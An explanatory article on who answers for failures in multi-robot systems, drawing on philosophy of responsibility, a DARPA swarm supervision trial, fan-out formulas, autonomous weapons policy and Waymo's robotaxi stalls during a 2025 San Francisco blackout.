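# Accountability in networks of robots that share work and space

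## From controlling one robot to answering for many

In a multi-robot system, software, rules or people coordinate two or more robots whose actions affect one another. If a single operator runs all the robots, they form a fleet. In a swarm, many robots follow local rules and react to their neighbours without a central controller. A robot ecosystem is a looser arrangement in which robots from several makers or operators share space, tasks or information. They also depend on the same people and infrastructure, such as maintenance staff, lifts, doors and radio networks.

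Accountability for robots means that an identified person or organisation must explain what happened, correct it and bear the consequences. This is usually easy to arrange for one robot with one owner. It is harder for many robots, and most of the reasons appear even in a small case.

Suppose three robots deliver medicine inside a hospital at night. A courier firm's robot carries the package, the hospital's robot opens a secured door, and a security contractor's robot checks that the storeroom behind the door has room to unload. Another company supplies the coordination layer, the software that allocates tasks, routes or rights of way among the robots. One night the door stays shut and the medicine arrives four hours late. In the morning every robot passes its self-test, so the tests don't show who should answer for the delay.

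### What changes when there are several robots

An engineer can check whether a single robot did what its program prescribes. She can do the same for each of the three robots in the hospital, and she may find that all three followed their programs.

One difficulty is that several robots need the same corridor, lift, charging point or radio channel, and a good route for one can block another. There has to be a rule for which robot goes first, and whoever writes it is setting priorities, even if it looks like traffic management at the time.

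A conflict over a resource can become a deadlock, where each robot waits for something that another will not release. If the hospital corridor is narrow, the carrier may stop right in front of the door and wait there for it to open. The door robot needs that patch of floor to swing the door, so it waits for the carrier to move. Each program is sensible on its own, since a carrier should not wander off with medicine and a door robot should not push a door into a loaded machine. Together, however, they leave both robots standing still all night, although neither program contains an instruction to do so.

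Failures can also spread. In another version of the night's events, the inspector's camera mistakes a reflection on a wet floor for an obstacle and reports the storeroom as blocked. The coordination layer therefore keeps the door closed, the carrier waits in the corridor, and a cleaning robot that has no part in the delivery finds its route cut off. When a nurse notices, she sees a stalled cleaning robot that has nothing wrong with it. Testing each robot in isolation would have caught neither the deadlock nor the full extent of this chain, because both depend on the robots working together.

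How far a failure spreads, and whom to contact about it, depends partly on where decisions are made. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sorts coordination methods by who decides when robots work together. Under central coordination, one planner assigns tasks or roles to every robot. Under decentralised coordination, each robot decides for itself when to team up and with whom, often by sending out requests for help. In a hierarchy, team leaders instruct the robots below them. Decentralised systems can grow more easily and avoid the single point of failure that a central planner creates, though they typically rely on communication or negotiation among the robots. Central coordination is probably better for accountability, because the planner is a single place to look for a log.

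In the hospital, the coordination layer allocates the delivery, while each robot decides for itself how to avoid a collision. Decision authority is the right to make a particular decision that the other machines must follow. Different parts of the system therefore have authority over different decisions, and engineers need further rules for passing it from one machine to another.

Roboticists often use the words cooperation, coordination and collaboration interchangeably. In their survey, Karam and colleagues try to distinguish them using the example of a warehouse full of packages. Robots cooperate if they share a goal and do not intend to impede one another, though the survey's authors concede that "intention" is an awkward notion for engineered systems. Robots that only cooperate may pick packages at random, so two may head for the same box. They coordinate when they exchange information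 so that their actions fit together. For example, each robot announces which box it is going for, and the others choose different ones. Collaboration adds a joint capability, as when three robots carry a box that none of them could move alone. Robots that happen to reach the same box together might occasionally manage this by luck, but in practice it nearly always takes coordination.

By this measure the hospital robots collaborate, at least when the door opens. But the scheme rests on a shared goal, which robots with different owners often lack. The essay *Multi-Agent Systems*, which deals with groups that mix people and computer agents, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that has to coordinate with the drivers and pedestrians around it, although they share no destination and are not a team. This wider sense of coordination, in which actions only have to remain compatible, is more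 useful for robot ecosystems. A shared goal tends to hide the question of who chose it, but when there is no team, somebody clearly has to choose the norms that keep the parties out of each other's way. *Multi-Agent Systems* leaves that choice to communities of use, policy-making organisations and governments, outside the research effort.

### Kinds of responsibility

Responsibility is a general word for several kinds of tie between someone and an outcome. The version of the night in which the floor was wet is an example.

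The inspector's false report is causally responsible for the delay, because without it the door would have opened. So is the water on the floor, though nobody would blame it. Responsibility by role comes with a position. If the night supervisor's job includes checking on stalled deliveries, she had a duty here whether or not she caused anything. Blame requires more than either. The person must have done something wrong or neglected something, and must have been able to know better and act differently. Accountability, as defined above, falls on whoever has to explain, correct and bear consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm.

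Each of these can apply without the others. The hospital might have to pay even if nobody in it deserves blame, and the security contractor might owe an explanation for a camera fault that no reasonable test would have found. In *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish between autonomous agents that are responsible, blameworthy, accountable and sanctionable. They argue that systems of such agents need formal tools for reasoning about these differences. Other researchers try to calculate each machine's share in a failure.

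Companies already exploit the distinctions, as two crashes from 2016 illustrate. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) compares them. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Nobody was hurt, and Google accepted "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode collided with a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the car died. Tesla expressed sympathy and stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised technical improvements. Nyholm thinks Tesla's promise admitted, in a way, that its product may have been part of the cause, even though the company denied legal and perhaps also moral responsibility.

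Victims can also be compensated without anyone being blamed. Nyholm discusses a proposal to make all users of automated cars pay for the harm collectively, through compulsory insurance or a tax. This might compensate a victim's family adequately, but people who suffer harm also tend to want some individual to be punished, and a fund does not satisfy that wish. The philosopher John Danaher calls this unmet wish a retribution gap.

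### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

The best-known argument that robots can leave nobody responsible concerns single machines. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results as long as the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, people blame its maker.

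A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this division, because the manual no longer determines its behaviour. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a considerable sum of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters in response to traffic in the building, and that nobody could have predicted this wait. Better engineering would not remove the problem altogether, because a system that uses reinforcement learning improves by trial and error and so has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

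His lifts resemble a fleet more than he acknowledges. Elsewhere in the article he describes a tower with sixteen lifts controlled by one learning program, which sends idle lifts to wait on a floor where a conference is taking place. A lift waiting there is unavailable to people on other floors. Some problems in such a building come from competition for a shared resource, and would remain even if the software never learned anything.

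The argument also has a weak step, because unpredictability alone does not seem to excuse anyone, as Nyholm points out. If a person knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm, others can sensibly hold her responsible for the harm, even though she could neither predict nor control what it did. Matthias himself allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. So somebody is still responsible for the decision to put a machine to work, even when its learning removes control over a particular act. It is less clear how much of the responsibility gap this fills. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide it into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, and a deployer who accepts the blame might still be unable to give the public an explanation.

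Two fixed programs from two companies are enough to cause the deadlock in the hospital corridor and keep the door shut, even if neither robot learns. This is closer to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, which Thompson (1980) formulated for government. Many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, so it is difficult to assign moral responsibility to any one of them. The usual responses hold the person at the top responsible for everything or spread responsibility over the whole body, and Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person contributed to the outcome and did so willingly. People can offer excuses on either point. The courier firm might offer a causal excuse, that the door would have stayed shut whatever its carrier did. The door robot's programmer might offer an excuse about knowledge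 and will, that he had no way of knowing how other companies' machines park. Somebody then has to check whether these excuses are true.

Computing brought the problem into engineering. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) returns to four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of its authors, described in 1996. They are many hands, treating bugs as a fact of life for which nobody answers, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. All four could appear in the hospital within an hour of the discovery.

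In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine into a result for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the result. In the door case, the security contractor would be responsible for the false report, the software company for the lack of any alarm after ten minutes, and the hospital for leaving the corridor without staff. The case seems more likely to be one of fragmentation than a void. The practical difficulty is that no one party has to answer for the delay as a whole.

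Nyholm replies to worries about gaps more generally, arguing that robots seldom act on their own. He grants that an automated car or a military robot has fairly sophisticated agency, since it can pursue goals and adapt to its surroundings. But he distinguishes agency supervised by an authority that can step in from responsible agency, which involves understanding criticism and defending or changing one's conduct in response. On his account, current robots mostly act in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage. When a robot causes harm, we should therefore look at who held which role in that hierarchy.

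This is persuasive for a single car and its maker, and it refutes the idea that nobody is in charge of the machine. But Nyholm's examples are cars and weapons, each with something like one chain of command, while the hospital has four. Every robot there has a supervisor, but nobody may be supervising the robots as a group unless a contract gives that job to the company behind the coordination layer. His reply therefore answers Matthias's responsibility gap better than it answers Thompson's problem of many hands.

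### Why researchers want robot ecosystems

Some roboticists argue, mainly on grounds of capability and cost, that robots of different owners should work together, although keeping them apart might seem better.

Prorok (2025), in *Extending robot minds through collective learning*, calls the trend towards generalist robots with massive, monolithic AI models unsustainable, and proposes a "mixture-of-robots" in which specialised machines learn and work together. Gardner (2025), who quotes her at length, explains why. A large model can need hundreds of gigabytes of working memory, so it has to run off the robot, and it responds too slowly for high-frequency control loops. Each further gain in performance also takes a disproportionate increase in energy, data or training time. Prorok would rather build "collectives of interdependent, diverse, and specialized robots". She expects machines that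 learn together to get better at recognising their own limits, and so when they need a partner.

Sharmita Dey, a robotics researcher at ETH Zurich, comes to a similar view from the side of human contact. Dey (2025), in *Redefining Robot Generalization Through Interactive Intelligence*, objects that her field still portrays robots as single, autonomous decision-makers with limited human involvement. In a Viewpoint in *Science Robotics* in 2026, Dey, Riener and Dosen argue for "alliance-aware" models that learn with humans and other robots, "not merely for them". They list six things that such models need:

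- interaction priors, roughly a starting stock of expectations about how encounters go
- partner modelling, or an estimate of what the other party believes and wants
- modular policies, which designers can recombine
- adaptation to local norms
- a memory that keeps track of trust
- communication

With these, the authors hope, a robot could switch social roles and work with unfamiliar partners in homes, factories, clinics and field operations.

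Both Viewpoints argue for a research direction, so they do not establish that such ecosystems would work at scale. These ecosystems could make accountability easier or harder. Modules with clear boundaries might make a fault easier to locate. But a robot that learns from its partners will get some of its behaviour from machines and people its maker has never encountered, which combines Matthias's problem with Thompson's.

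In the Nautilus interview *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), Dey says that humans should supervise what a robot learns, beginning with controlled experiences before it goes out into the world, though she concedes that this would not prevent every problem. Asked how one would know who is to blame when an interaction goes wrong, she says she would first assume that the robot failed to follow or anticipate the human's needs, because it is still learning. This is a reasonable way to start looking for the cause, but it does not yet identify a person or company to hold responsible.

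### From duties of design to four questions

In 2009, the roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods proposed laws of responsible robotics that put the duties on people. The laws were meant to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional ones, which require the robot itself to avoid harming humans, obey them and protect its own existence. Murphy and Woods's first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole work system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. In practice, this requires a safety plan, checklists, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and a built-in response to a lost signal. Designers cannot excuse a failure by saying that a particular disturbance was unpredictable, because some disturbance was virtually certain.

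The second law requires a robot to respond to people in ways that suit their roles. It may ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds her authority to have a superior confirm the order. Under the third law, a robot should have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can hand over control smoothly when people or other agents need to take it. Clumsy handovers are known to contribute to automation failures, and Murphy and Woods argue that designers who neglect this problem breach their ethical duty.

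These duties would have helped in the hospital. A recorder would have shown which robot was waiting for what, and a smooth handover would have let the nurse back the carrier up by a metre. But the second law depends on the nurse having a settled role towards the robot. She works for the hospital and the carrier belongs to a courier firm, so four organisations would first have to agree on what she may tell it to do. For the same reason, requiring robots to be accountable to human priorities demands little until someone says which humans. Breaking the requirement into four questions makes it definite enough to check.

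1. Who sets the priorities? The hospital may want medicine to go before cleaning, while the courier firm may want its carrier back for the next paying job. Some line in the coordination layer will rank these, and a person or organisation has to have chosen the ranking and be able to change it.
2. Who can intervene, and how fast? A supervisor who can open the door from a control room has power over the outcome only if an alarm reaches her in time and she is not busy with other robots. The right to intervene and the practical ability to do so need separate evidence.
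3. What record do the operators keep? Four companies may hold four logs with clocks that disagree. Without a common record of messages, decisions and human commands, nobody can test the excuses that Thompson describes, and the deadlock looks like a door that happened to be slow.
4. Who must repair or pay? Repair includes changing the rule that caused the deadlock, which may sit in a program that the injured party's contractor does not own. The companies can settle much of this among themselves by contract before the first delivery. A patient who waited four hours for the medicine is not a party to those contracts and would have to rely on the law of liability.

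## One person supervising a hundred robots

Whether a supervisor can step in when a robot gets into trouble depends partly on how many other robots need her at that moment. The OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tested this outdoors with real machines. DARPA imagined small infantry units each using 250 or more drones and ground robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured how two commanders coped in the programme's final exercise. Their data support a more qualified answer than the "Yes!" they give to the question in their title.

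### The trial at Fort Campbell

The exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker were on a team that brought small commercial drones and wheeled robots, costing about $750 to $3,900 each. They had to search the town for intelligence, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed square codes on walls and boxes represented clues, explosives, civilians and enemies. Some had a Bluetooth transmitter that could disable a robot, which then had to abandon its task until a "medic" revived it.

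The commander stood in an upstairs room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander gave orders as tactics, such as "Surveil", which tells a group of robots to inspect a building. Software called the dispatcher then picked nearby robots with the right cameras, and each robot planned its own route without anyone steering it. The commander could also name particular robots, but this took longer. Before a mission, the team combined many tactics into a plan, and the commander started each phase with a signal. Drones flew back to the launch area on their own when they finished. DARPA calls such a group a swarm, but it is closer to a fleet because it has a central dispatcher and a single operator.

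On the main days with a single commander, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles available. The total passed the hundred in the title only when the team added simulated vehicles, which looked much the same in the headset. On 16 November, when important visitors came to watch, the commander had 91 real vehicles and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The count reached 103 after 30 simulated vehicles had joined. The team placed its largest real force, 140 vehicles, in the launch area on the last day, when two commanders worked at once and deployed 110 vehicles between them.

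"One person" also needs qualifying, because other people changed batteries, watched for danger near the launch area and ran the dispatcher. A team member sometimes told the commander which building to inspect next, so the person giving orders to the robots did not always set the priorities. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team made this division explicit by splitting the human work into five roles. Its commander set the objectives but did "not directly command the swarm", which was an operator's job.

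### What the workload figures show

Adams and colleagues wanted to know how often the commander had too much to do. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks used these signals to estimate the commander's mental, physical, auditory and speech workload. Every five seconds, the researchers combined these estimates into an overall score from 0 to 100, and they counted 60 or above as overload. An experimenter also asked the commander for a rating about every ten minutes.

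Across twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores, about 3%, fell in the overload range, and none were low enough to suggest that the commander had too little to do. The share in the overload range was much higher, at 16% (70 of 432), during the visitors' 35 minutes on 16 November. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds and came the next day, while the mobile network that linked the robots to the dispatcher kept failing.

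These peaks matter more for accountability than the average does, because the commander was most likely to be overloaded when the robots most needed help. The peaks tended to come when robots had blocked one another over the launch area, when the commander could not tell which robots the enemy had disabled, or when communications broke down. One commander said "We were flying blind" of a period when the team kept giving orders even though the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

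The 3% figure is fairly uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model of someone supervising one large drone, although watching dozens of vehicles is largely visual work. The noise meter kept cutting out, and they replaced the missing readings with random values from a plausible range. Stress raises the heart rate, which probably inflated the estimates of physical effort. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33, while the sensor-based scores averaged 47.

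The trial also had only two commanders. Both had helped to build the system since 2017 and spent several hours a week using it. On 17 November, one of them repaired a fault in the display in the middle of a shift, which an ordinary soldier or warehouse supervisor could not have done. The trial therefore shows that two experts could do the job, but not how many other people could. It also measured how busy they were rather than how good their decisions were. In a statement quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams called the result a first step towards the data that large-scale drone delivery would need, since a delivery business would have to make one person responsible for very many drones.

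In the final shift, the two commanders divided the town into an eastern and a western half. The software's designers had planned for only one commander, so its log did not identify who had issued each order. The log also omitted some of the mission plan's orders. One commander said afterwards that it had taken effort to work out whether something near the boundary resulted from their own actions or their colleague's. If a drone had hurt somebody there, an investigator would have had the same difficulty and less information than the commanders.

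### How many robots one person can serve

Researchers had a formula for this long before OFFSET. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed fan-out in 2003 as one way to measure how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can look after at once:

FO = 1 + NT/IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can be left alone, and interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. Once the supervisor has dealt with one robot, she has NT minutes before it needs her again. In that time she can help NT/IT others, so she can serve 1 + NT/IT robots in total. If a robot can work alone for 60 minutes and each intervention takes half a minute, she can serve 1 + 60/0.5 = 121 robots.

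This is an upper limit because 121 interventions of half a minute take 60.5 minutes, which is one full cycle and leaves the supervisor no free time. The formula also assumes that the robots need help at independent times, and even then a few requests will coincide by chance and form a queue. If something stops all 121 robots together, the last one waits an hour, even if the supervisor works as fast as the formula assumes. Robotaxi fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan have since had many simultaneous requests for help on public roads.

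Other assumptions lower the number further. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the model ignores false alarms and assumes the operator switches from one robot to the next in sequence. If false alarms make each robot call every 30 minutes instead of every 60, fan-out drops from 121 to 61.

Neglect time also depends partly on trust. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead use activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. A robot may be able to carry on for an hour in a place where nobody would want to leave it unwatched that long. A supervisor who insists on checking each robot for half a minute every ten minutes can manage 21 robots, however capable they are.

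OFFSET partly avoided this limit by changing what counted as an intervention. The plan for 16 November opened with eight tactics for the whole force, so the commander was in a sense supervising eight activities rather than 91 machines. The advantage disappeared whenever an order had to name individual robots. On some shifts, the dispatcher would assign real and simulated drones to the same tactic. A real drone taking off at the wrong moment could have endangered the safety crew, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand. One commander felt "red lined" by this sort of work. Under the formula, interaction time had gone up, so one person could handle fewer robots.

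### Changing what the robots do

A supervisor also has to be able to redirect the robots as well as stop them. In *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, IJtsma and Hargis draw on earlier work on joint activity, which holds that partners have to make their actions observable, predictable and directable. Directability means that people can change what the machines do as priorities change. For example, a nurse who learns that a patient has become critical needs to send the medicine robot to another ward mid-delivery, and stopping it in the corridor would be little help. IJtsma and Hargis add that such coordination takes attention, because someone has to monitor the other party and redirect it.

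A commander using the OFFSET system could stop a robot, nudge it out of a jam, call it back or assign it a new tactic. But one commander said there was "no real mechanism" for changing the mission plan during a mission. If the robots discovered a new threat, the commander had to improvise separate orders alongside the plan. The launch took little work, but it was an anxious moment because a wrong signal at the start could do a lot of damage.

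Other OFFSET researchers let a person redirect a group without naming any robot. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) presents a system in which the user marks regions of interest on a tablet, and the robots adjust their paths to spend more of their time there. This lets the user change priorities with little effort, but it would be less useful to someone who needs a particular drone to leave a particular street.

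Redirecting a robot can also disrupt the work of the others. In *Should we get involved?*, Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025) tried to measure this disruption in a computer simulation of robots dismantling a nuclear site. They varied the size of the team (four, six, eight or ten robots) and whether a central planner assigned tasks or the robots bid for them in an auction. They also compared three levels of human involvement, in which an operator left the robots alone, took over a robot to help with its assigned task ("collaboration"), or took it away for some other purpose ("intervention"). They ran each of the 24 combinations 40 times. Every run contained nine requests, of which the team could complete at most seven.

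With a central planner, the average number of completed requests was as follows.

| Robots in the team | No human involvement | Collaboration | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.85 | 6.37 | 3.85 |
| 6 | 6.32 | 6.75 | 5.57 |
| 8 | 6.45 | 6.65 | 6.35 |
| 10 | 6.45 | 6.88 | 6.20 |

Across all runs, intervention led to about nine more failed tasks per run than no involvement, and collaboration led to about three fewer. Bolarinwa and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid human intervention if they can.

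A supervisor who read only the table would be wrong to take that advice at face value, because the simulation's rules produce much of the result. Any robot that the operator takes away from its task fails that task by definition. Collaboration helps because the researchers assumed that it cuts the difficulty of a task to a third. They calculate the chance of failure by adding a robot's accumulated radiation dose to the difficulty of its task and dividing by 200. With a dose of 20 and a difficulty of 60, the robot has a 40% chance of failing alone and a 20% chance with help. The main reason to want a human supervisor is that a person can notice a mistake and step in, but the simulated operator is software that picks a robot at random.

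Taking a robot away reduced the number of completed requests by an average of two in a team of four, but by only a quarter of a request in a team of ten, because other robots could take over the abandoned task. An operator who wants people to be able to change the robots' priorities should therefore probably pay for some spare robots.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) suggests that sharing robots among more supervisors may not relieve overload immediately. In two studies with 34 participants in total, people monitored simulated drone swarms whose size changed between episodes. Small changes in size had little effect on performance. After a small decrease, participants still felt about as burdened as before, while a large change in either direction seemed to reset their sense of workload. If this holds outside the laboratory, handing a few robots to a colleague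 may help an overloaded supervisor less than handing over a large share of them.

### Approving what a group does

When a commander orders a group of robots to inspect a building, she approves a goal and a general way of pursuing it. She usually does not choose the individual robots or their routes, and she may never learn that one of them nearly hit a power line. Managers in human organisations also normally approve projects without watching every step, but they can ask their staff afterwards why they did what they did. The commander has only the log, and at Fort Campbell the log was sometimes incomplete.

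IJtsma and Hargis distinguish between the competency to do a task, the authority to do it and the responsibility for its outcome. Someone supervising a group of robots can have some of these without the others. When the OFFSET display ran half a minute late, the commander still had the authority to send out robots and would presumably have had to answer for the result. But the commander had largely lost the competency, because nobody can steer a group well without knowing where it is, and so barely had the control that Matthias considers necessary for responsibility.

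It seems fair to hold a commander responsible for choosing a tactic, for launching it at a sensible time and for continuing when the display was obviously out of date. If the dispatcher picks an unsuitable robot, the people who wrote and approved the dispatcher's rules probably bear more of the responsibility. This distinction made little difference at Fort Campbell, since the commanders were also developers. In a commercial fleet, the supervisor might be a shift worker who has never met the programmers, and her employer could easily treat her approval of a tactic as approval of everything the robots then did. A fair arrangement would need a record of both her order and what she saw when she gave it.

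### Human judgment over armed swarms

The stakes are highest when a group of robots can use force. No live weapons appear in the OFFSET results, but the scenario included robots with simulated payloads for securing enemies. When a robot's camera recognised a printed code, its software looked up what the code represented and triggered any response the scenario required. Adams and colleagues don't describe the commander separately approving that step, although commanders did send robots to deal with particular targets.

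The codes also reduced the hardest part of the job, telling a civilian from an enemy, to reading a label. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more errors and add to the commander's workload. The commander also could not simply look before acting. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited. Inside buildings, the robots had no connection at all.

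US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander who understands the weapons and the area might satisfy the standard with one order to sixty drones. This flexibility is convenient for an army, but makes it harder to show afterwards that a commander exercised too little judgment.

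Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits weapons operating without meaningful human control. It argued in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap* that commanders, programmers and manufacturers could all escape liability for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or are designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. The number of robots matters most for supervision, because a commander who can stop any one of a hundred drones within seconds may still be unable to stop ten that go wrong in different places.

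Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Their expert group has a mandate to work out elements of a possible instrument, which may or may not be binding, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026. In early October, before the conference, no such treaty existed, so each state could still largely decide for itself how many armed machines one person may supervise.

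## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

Two robotaxi companies have had many vehicles need help at the same moment, a situation the fan-out formula leaves out. In December 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, blocked junctions in San Francisco during a power cut. Three months later, at least 100 taxis run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Each fleet had a single operator, so it was clear which company to call. In San Francisco, however, the emergency services struggled to get an answer, and the city had little power over what the company did next.

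### The evening of 20 December

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but when a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a course of action. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the car does not have to follow their advice.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes, however, a car first sends a request for a person to confirm that it may go, and it waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the blackout, says the company introduced these checks during its early deployment out of caution.

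The blackout began with a fire at a substation of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). It affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, as Fortune reported. The most detailed account of what the cars did is in a filing that Waymo (2026) made to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses its passenger service. The San Francisco Chronicle also obtained the mayor's text messages to the company, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reprints its report. Together they give this sequence:

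- At about noon, the first signals went dark. For several hours, Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 pm, Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
- At 4 pm, the company told the Chronicle that it was still serving the city and monitoring the situation.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
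- At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its taxi service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back to the depot.
- At 8:24 pm, Mawakana wrote that all the locations were clear. They had been clear since before seven, but nobody had told the mayor.

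Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems, which by Waymo's own timeline was just under an hour before it did. Waymo had an early sign of trouble two hours before that, when its depots lost power, although the cars were apparently still coping then. Suspending service earlier would have kept cars from taking new passengers into the affected area and shortened the queue for help, but it wouldn't have cleared the streets immediately, because cars returning to their depots also have to cross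 junctions where the traffic lights are out.

### What the figure of 1,500 counts

The city's account is much more critical than Waymo's. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In its blog post, Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout.

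The figure of 1,500 refers to stops, not cars. Waymo told the CPUC that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and that they logged 1,593 "stoppage events". The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. That is an average of just under two stops per car, so some cars must have stopped more than once. The Voice of San Francisco noticed this, but other outlets mistakenly reported 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which makes the fleet look about twice as large as it was.

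The number of stops is only a rough guide to the harm. Waymo points out that it includes ordinary delays, such as a car waiting behind another stationary vehicle. But it leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes, and a car that blocked a junction for an hour counts the same as one that waited for three minutes. Since each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, which would have been a more useful measure.

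The 7,000 crossings and the 1,593 stops could include some of the same cars, since a car that waited ten minutes for permission and then crossed safely could appear in both totals. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The remaining stops, at most 63, ended in a manual retrieval, which agrees with the city's number. In *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), from the public broadcaster KQED, a Waymo spokesman gives nearly the same breakdown, with 62 retrievals by the company's own roadside staff or tow trucks and two cases in which first responders had to move a car.

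Waymo had a record of the stops from the start, and the dispute was about who could see it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative refused to give the number of stalled cars and called it a trade secret, to "skeptical chuckles" from the audience. The company disclosed the number three weeks later, but said it was doing so voluntarily and might keep similar figures confidential in future.

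### How the queue for help grew

Waymo has not said how often its cars request help, how long an answer takes, or how many assistants were on duty that evening. In February 2026 it put the usual number on duty at about 70 worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. All seven American companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars need help, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Nobody outside Waymo can therefore calculate the real delay, but a hypothetical example shows how such a queue behaves.

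Suppose N = 1,000 cars share 50 helpers, and each helper can clear two requests a minute, so together they clear at most X = 100 requests a minute. During a blackout, each car drives for Z = 5 minutes, comes to a signal it is unsure about, and stands still for R minutes until it gets an answer.

One round of driving and waiting takes Z + R minutes, so the whole fleet sends N/(Z + R) requests a minute. When the helpers have no time to spare, the queue grows until the cars send requests only as fast as the helpers clear them. At that point X = N/(Z + R), which gives the average wait:

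R = N/X − Z = 1000/100 − 5 = 5 minutes

Every car drives for five minutes and then stands for five, so half the fleet is standing still at any moment.

Now suppose that on an ordinary day each car asks for help once an hour. The fleet sends about 17 requests a minute, a sixth of what the same number of helpers can handle. Each car waits about half a minute, the time a helper needs to answer, so only about eight cars are standing still at once. The formula for R no longer applies, because it assumes that the helpers are always busy.

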